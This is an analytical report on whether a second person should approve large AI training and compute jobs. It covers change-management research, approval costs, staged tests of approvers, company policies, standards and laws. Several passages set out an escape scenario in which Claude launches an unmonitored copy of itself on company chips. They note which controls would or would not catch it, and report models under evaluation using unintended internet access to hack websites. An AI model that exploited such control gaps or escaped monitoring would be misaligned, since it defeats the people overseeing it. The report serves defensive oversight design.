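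Staff may improve or withdraw weak proposals before a board meets, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that the board is useless. The FCA also found fewer incidents at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year. *The New Change Management*, by the analyst firm Forrester, found that effective change management correlated with better availability, but that sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or the rate of failed changes.

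DORA still agrees that nobody should control a whole process alone, and recommends that a colleague on the same team approve each change during code review. It also suggests software that blocks any change that would raise computing costs beyond a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it. This is close to an approval threshold for compute jobs. DORA thinks boards should help teams coordinate and decide important trade-offs between speed and risk. A committee would fit that role if it considered only the first use of a more capable model, but not if it considered every prompt edit.

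### More changes to review

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which surveyed about 5,000 people, found that teams that used AI more delivered changes faster but less stably. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the improvements were real but not huge. About 38% of respondents said that more than 16% of their changes failed. DORA classed 17% of respondents as "constrained by process", meaning that their systems were stable but their inefficient procedures were accompanied by burnout and little useful output. The survey does not show whether approvals caused either problem.

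In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey explain that developers often spend the time they save writing code on checking it. DORA's 2026 report on the returns from AI emphasises strong reviews. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the DORA report describes a fall in productivity for one to three months before output rises, and warns that AI multiplies existing problems where reviews and workflows are weak.

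The music service Spotify had to revise its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity when its monthly code changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

### What colleagues find when they review code

Review by a colleague can be quick. A 2018 study by Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues covered nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median change passed review in less than four hours, compared with roughly 15 to 20 hours in earlier studies of Chrome OS and of projects at Microsoft and AMD. Google's changes were small, with a median of 24 altered lines, and more than three quarters had only one reviewer. Developers spent about three hours a week on reviews.

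Speed does not measure how many faults the reviewers caught, and other research suggests that finding faults is a small part of what they do. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird classified 570 review comments at Microsoft in 2013. Developers and managers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only about 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were minor errors of logic. Comments on making the code cleaner or easier to read were twice as common. In 2009, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius found that about 75% of the defects identified in reviews did not affect what the program did.

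Reviewers miss many security flaws. Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers in 2013 to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. On average they found between two and three, nobody found all seven, and about a fifth found none. More experienced reviewers did not reliably do better.

In an experiment with 150 developers, published in 2022, Larissa Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection further. An approver of a training run should therefore get specific questions, such as whether the size fits the purpose and who could copy the weights, instead of a general request to review the job.

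### What a two-hour wait costs

A two-hour wait for approval of a job that needs 1,024 GPUs wastes 2,048 GPU-hours only if all the GPUs stand idle. If the scheduler runs other jobs on them in the meantime, the company loses no computing time, and the wait only delays the research.

Suppose staff request 50 such jobs a week, each job runs for 72 hours, and each approval takes two hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, the weekly chip cost would be as follows.

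| Chips during the wait | GPU-hours lost | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| All idle | 102,400 | $307,200 |
| 95% busy with other jobs | 5,120 | $15,360 |
| All busy with other jobs | 0 | $0 |

Even in the worst case, a two-hour wait wastes only 2.8% as much computing as the 72-hour jobs will use. For a three-hour job, the same wait would waste two thirds as much computing as the job itself uses, unless the scheduler waits for approval before reserving chips.

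Approval also takes staff time. The 50 waits add up to 100 hours, but researchers can usually do other work while they wait. If the researcher loses half an hour of useful work to each wait and the approver spends another half hour on each review, the total is 50 hours a week. At an assumed $150 an hour, that costs $7,500 a week, or $390,000 a year, somewhat more than the roughly $250,000 that an average company pays for an auditor's attestation under section 404. At 900 reviews a week, the upper estimate for a 128-chip threshold on a busy cluster, the approvers alone would need 450 hours, which is full-time work for about 11 people.

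These figures leave out the value of getting a result sooner, which could exceed all the other costs when companies are racing to release a model. They also assume a typical wait, and a few very long waits may do more damage. A request sent at 6 p.m. on Friday and answered at 9 a.m. on Monday waits 63 hours. Having approvers on call at weekends would prevent this, and a company should track its longest waits as well as the median. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends measuring how long changes wait for approval, separately for low, medium and high risk.

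### Why accident rates say little about misuse

The surveys and records above count changes that went wrong by accident. An unauthorised training run might never appear in them, because it could work perfectly without disrupting any service, and so would not meet DORA's definition of a failed change.

Deliberate misuse is also too rare to affect an average. If staff submit 28,000 jobs a week, or almost 1.5 million a year, and one of them is malicious, stopping that job would lower the share of bad jobs by less than 0.0001 percentage points. No survey could detect that difference, however much harm the job would have done. An approval rule may also deter some people from trying, and there would be no record of that. DORA found no benefit from outside approval, which is some evidence that it doesn't reduce mistakes, but almost no evidence about whether it prevents deliberate misuse by a person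 acting alone.

To test whether a second approver reduces mistakes, a company could randomly assign medium-risk changes to one approver or two and compare the failure rates. If 3.8% of changes fail with one approver, detecting a drop to 1.9% with two would take about 1,200 changes in each group, assuming the usual statistical standards. A large company could collect that many within months.

To measure how well approval stops misuse, the company has to stage attempts itself. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Counting real attacks at those checkpoints would not have revealed the weakness.

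An AI company could run a similar exercise with faulty test requests, which also help to keep approvers attentive. A director or outside assessor would authorise the requests, and only a few people would know about them. One might ask for far more chips than its purpose needs, another might send the weights to an unsuitable place, and a third might carry an executive's name and an urgent deadline. The organisers would count how many faulty requests the approvers passed and check whether they refused the others for the right reason. They should also include unusual but legitimate requests, since an approver who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

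Authorisation also matters for the people being tested. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the developers of the Linux kernel without the project's consent. When this became widely known in 2021, a leading maintainer stopped accepting the university's contributions, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

The number of tests limits what a company can conclude. If approvers refuse all *n* improper requests, the highest rate of wrongful approval that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is:

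r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 requests, that is about 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 requests with no wrongful approvals. Most companies could not run that many without their approvers noticing, so the exercise is better at revealing a serious weakness than at confirming that a system is good. It also measures attention and deference much better than collusion, since an approver who would help a close friend may still refuse a stranger's request.

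### Ways to shorten the wait

Approving routine classes of change in advance saves the most time, because people review fewer requests. The FCA's figures support spending more time on major changes, which failed more than twice as often as changes overall. DORA and Forrester both criticise companies for treating every change the same. Software should sort the changes, because staff might describe a risky one as routine.

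Approval can also run in parallel with testing. If the tests take six hours and approval takes four, doing both at once takes six hours instead of ten. This works for questions that don't depend on the test results, such as who will use a model and what tools it may have. For new weights, the approver will usually need the results before deciding, but can study the plan during the tests and review only the results afterward.

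Staged release lets a company approve a change with less certainty, because fewer people are affected if it goes wrong. But a small trial may not reveal a rare fault. If a chatbot handles 10 million messages a day and a fault affects one in 10,000, a trial on 1% of messages would produce only about ten bad answers a day, and users might report none of them. Staged release therefore works better for changes whose failures are obvious, such as slow or missing replies, than for changes that could make a model subtly manipulative.

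Automatic rollback reduces the harm from a bad change if monitoring can detect the problem and the old version is ready to restore. But in DORA's 2025 survey, only 21% of respondents said they generally recovered from a failed change in less than an hour, and more than 40% needed at least a day. A company should practise rollbacks before relying on them to justify looser approval. DORA advises making the ordinary change process fast enough to use in an emergency, which would give people fewer reasons to bypass it.

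Rollback is little help with large training runs, because someone may already have copied the model. The simplest way to save time is to request approval earlier. Researchers often spend days preparing data and making short trial runs, and the approver can review the plan during that time. The researchers can send the final hashes when the files are ready, and the approver then only needs to confirm that they match the plan before signing. A large job may also have to queue for free chips, and a two-hour approval during a six-hour queue adds no delay.

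## What AI companies, standards and laws require

The second approvals that AI companies describe publicly are mostly for access to model weights, code changes, or the release of a new model. California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules for advanced AI, but none of them requires a second person to approve a compute job.

### Anthropic's approvals for weights and code

Anthropic proposed two-party control for the whole industry in 2023. In October 2024, it listed multi-party authorisation for access to its own model weights among its non-binding plans. The control was in use by May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for a set of protections against weapons-related misuse and theft of the weights.

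Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an approval process for access to model weights. An employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

Anthropic also tightened its change management for the code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure. Some changes to these repositories need additional reviews, programmers must sign their changes cryptographically, and designated teams own the critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes. Outside companies that host Anthropic's models must have multi-party code review and approval controls for access to model deployments.

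The company also has security reviews of infrastructure changes. If it stores its cluster quotas in the files that these reviews cover, quota changes would be reviewed too, but the report doesn't specify where the quotas are stored.

These ASL-3 measures are meant to stop "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process model weights. ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access. Most people who can start a large training run would probably count as sophisticated insiders, because training processes weights. A colleague's refusal might still stop such a person, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections would do so reliably. Anthropic widened this exclusion when it revised its policy in May 2025.

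### Compute in Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, extends the second approval beyond weights to "other sensitive resources". It does not name these resources, which could include large compute jobs, and Anthropic withheld part of the description for public safety reasons.

However, the report's discussion of unauthorised deployments suggests that they are not. Anthropic considers a scenario in which Claude starts an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's chips, or obtains privileged access to a model that is already running, and continues for days or longer. One defence it lists is that chips are so valuable that many employees might notice and investigate unwanted use. Anthropic rates this as a weak mitigating factor and concedes that even one successful launch could have serious consequences. It does not list a required approval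 at launch among the defences.

If the scheduler held every job that opens protected weights until the job was approved, it would block the unmonitored copy. It would not block privileged requests to a model that is already running, because those need no new job. The company would need a second person to approve the credentials for those requests.

Human code review has a gap in the same area. Anthropic requires a person to review code before it enters a shared codebase. Claude also reviews the code automatically, and can comment on a change but not block it. In a later report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said the reviewed codebases hold most of the nontrivial code used directly in model development and infrastructure, but only some of its research code. A researcher could therefore run an experiment with code nobody else had read, much as Google allows for iterative machine-learning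 work.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that most of the company's reinforcement learning had resumed after a pause, but that some high-risk training environments would stay closed until someone had manually reviewed them. This control was already in use, but it applied to particular environments and not to large jobs in general. Anthropic was also building controls on internal inference to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, though someone doing so deliberately would be harder to stop.

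### Who approves Anthropic's largest decisions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Under the policy, a designated staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. Some decisions also involve the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and whose members hold no shares in the company.

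| Decision | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| A regular report on the risks of Anthropic's models, and the plans that depend on it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| The same report, if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose | The board and the trust as well |
| A change to the policy | The board, after consulting the trust |
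| The choice of outside reviewers for a risk report | The trust, after Anthropic consults the board |

The policy therefore requires at least two people to approve the most important decisions. But they approve an assessment and the plans that follow from it, not a particular job with a fixed number of chips. The officer also works for a company that the chief executive runs, so the two may not be independent of each other.

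Under a goal archived in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the officer could let the company deploy a new model internally on a temporary basis before it had finished auditing the model's behaviour, and usually would. Another approval had to follow within a reasonable period. Anthropic retired that goal in October 2026, but its policy still requires risk reports to explain how it decided to deploy certain internal models.

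The policy does not commit Anthropic to keeping two-party authorisation. Earlier versions listed required security controls, which Anthropic came to consider "overly rigid". Anthropic now promises measures at least as robust as its existing ones but says the specifics may change. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts the veto points for the chief executive, board and trust among the policy's most important commitments. He still concludes that the policy depends on trusting Anthropic, because the company can change it at any time.

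Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter than its own plans. Once AI can replace a company's research staff or greatly accelerate progress, Anthropic recommends controls or monitoring that limit everyone's ability, including the chief executive's, to get around rules on internal use. It says it cannot promise to follow these recommendations on its own. Its own plan for that stage is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

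In its roadmap, Anthropic aims to establish those records by January 2027 and to complete most of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The records could reveal an unauthorised run, but they would not stop it from starting.

Anthropic's recent experience is another reason for caution. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company failed to notice that models under evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that three incidents involved hacking real websites. It found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

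### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was already using a similar system for model weights. Access to the storage that holds the weights required multi-party approval and expired after a set time. More than one person also had to approve changes to infrastructure code before they took effect.

The same description mentioned admission checks that limited each job's privileges and network access on OpenAI's research clusters, which run on Kubernetes. OpenAI therefore already had software at a point where unapproved jobs could be held, although it described using it for a different purpose.

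Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a group of staff reviews the most capable models and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether to deploy them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule their decisions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release. That power applies after a model has been trained.

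Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, included a security level at which its tools would stop people outside the core research team from accessing raw model weights on their own. This was a plan tied to future capabilities. The company had also promised safety reviews before public launches, and in September 2025 it extended them to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. This is closer to approving a large use of compute, but the company reviews the model rather than each job.

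Other developers' commitments are more general:

- **Meta** said in February 2025 that it would not release a model it judged high-risk, and would limit access to a core research team.
- **xAI** said in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. It had separately promised checks on prompt changes after the Grok incidents.
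- **Seventeen Chinese companies**, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments in December 2024 on testing models and protecting data and infrastructure.

None of these statements requires a second approval for individual compute jobs. This absence is weak evidence about what companies do in practice, because they may keep some controls secret, as Anthropic's redactions show. But it leaves outsiders with no published rule to check the companies against.

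### NIST's two controls and the SL5 draft

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, contains wording that companies can use for a multi-party approval rule. Two of its controls require dual authorisation, and each has a blank for the organisation to fill in.

| Control | What needs two people | How an AI company might fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) | Chosen privileged commands or other actions | Starting a job above 50,000 GPU-hours; opening protected weights for training |
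| CM-5(4) | Changes to chosen system components and information | The quota table, the list of approvers, the scheduler's submission script, a deployed model's system prompt |

An AI company would need both AC-3(2), which would cover the launch of a training run, and CM-5(4), which would stop one administrator from raising the approval threshold beforehand. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people's approval when safety depends on an immediate response. An engineer should not need a second person's approval to shut down a model that is causing harm.

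American federal agencies must use NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, but these two controls are optional even for them, because NIST does not include either in its baselines, the standard sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. Anthropic says its security programme incorporates standards from SP 800-53, but this statement does not show that it has adopted these two controls.

The SL5 draft of March 2026, by Thiergart and colleagues, applies dual authorisation to AI more directly, but each organisation defines its own list of the critical operations that need two people. A company could list only the copying of weights, leave out large training runs, and still say that it had implemented the control. A stronger standard would set a minimum list. The draft is also voluntary.

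### What the law demands

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including how it reviews those risks before using a model extensively. SB 53 lets the developer choose its methods and who makes these decisions.

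The law could still give multi-party approval legal force. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework required two people to approve every run above 50,000 GPU-hours, an executive who ignored the rule would expose the company to that penalty. The penalty also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, and they can amend the framework if they publish and explain the change.

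New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's SB 53, but developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days. Neither law requires a second approver, and an unauthorised training run that caused no harm might not count as a reportable incident under either.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

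The code addresses insider threats more specifically than the American laws. Its measures include background checks on people who might gain access to weights, explicit authorisation of each person and program with access, and checks for tampering with training data. Signatories must also tell EU regulators how they use a model to develop or evaluate other models. But an authorised researcher could start a very large job alone without breaching any of these measures.

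### Proposals for a government veto

A chief executive may be able to replace an employee who refuses to approve a job, but could not replace a government agency with the power to block it.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) sets out several ways a US agency could block or deter dangerous models. The agency might bar a developer from deploying more models until it corrects a violation, or restrict the use of models already deployed. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to seek these remedies in court. The framework focuses on deployment, so it would not stop a training run.

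Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing a government power to block risky training, along with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Software could enforce that delay much as it enforces an approval, by withholding the new model's weights from research jobs until the waiting period ended.

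Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law:

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. This is the closest to multi-party approval, with the government as the second party.
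- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set up a regulator and evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.

A veto over releases would still let a company train a model and use it internally, which is how Forethought expects a small group might gain power. A veto over training would come early enough, but the agency would have to judge a model that did not yet exist. The agency could not review thousands of jobs a week, so the company would still need its own scheduler to catch smaller jobs and keep each approved run within its limits.

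David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Large developers can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Anthropic's June framework partly addresses this problem by exempting companies that earn no more than $500 million a year from AI and spend no more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

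Safety advocates have the opposite complaint. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Advocates called the bill weaker than the main one then before Congress, according to The Next Web. A veto that requires such proof would be hard to use against a training run, because evidence of danger often comes from testing the finished model.

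### Outside reviewers and embedded assessors

Outside reviewers examine some of these companies' decisions but cannot block them. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. The reviewers publish their comments and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. The trust can also request a review, but thezvi noted that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. Risk reports appear every three to six months, so reviewers will often comment on runs that have already finished.

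Assessors embedded in a company can see more and see it sooner. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

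The announced arrangements let assessors observe and publish, but not veto a training run or a release. The comparison with bank examiners therefore overstates the assessors' power, since a bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to stop.

Publication can still put pressure on a company. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Customers, employees and legislators can act on such a finding, but only after the review is complete.

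Assessors also depend on employees who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust in handling sensitive information. One of them said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press. The three dispute OpenAI's account and said they feared the episode had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

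An assessor with enough access could test the approval requirement directly as well as interview employees. With the company's permission, METR's staff could submit a large job without the required approvals, check whether the scheduler held it, and publish the result.
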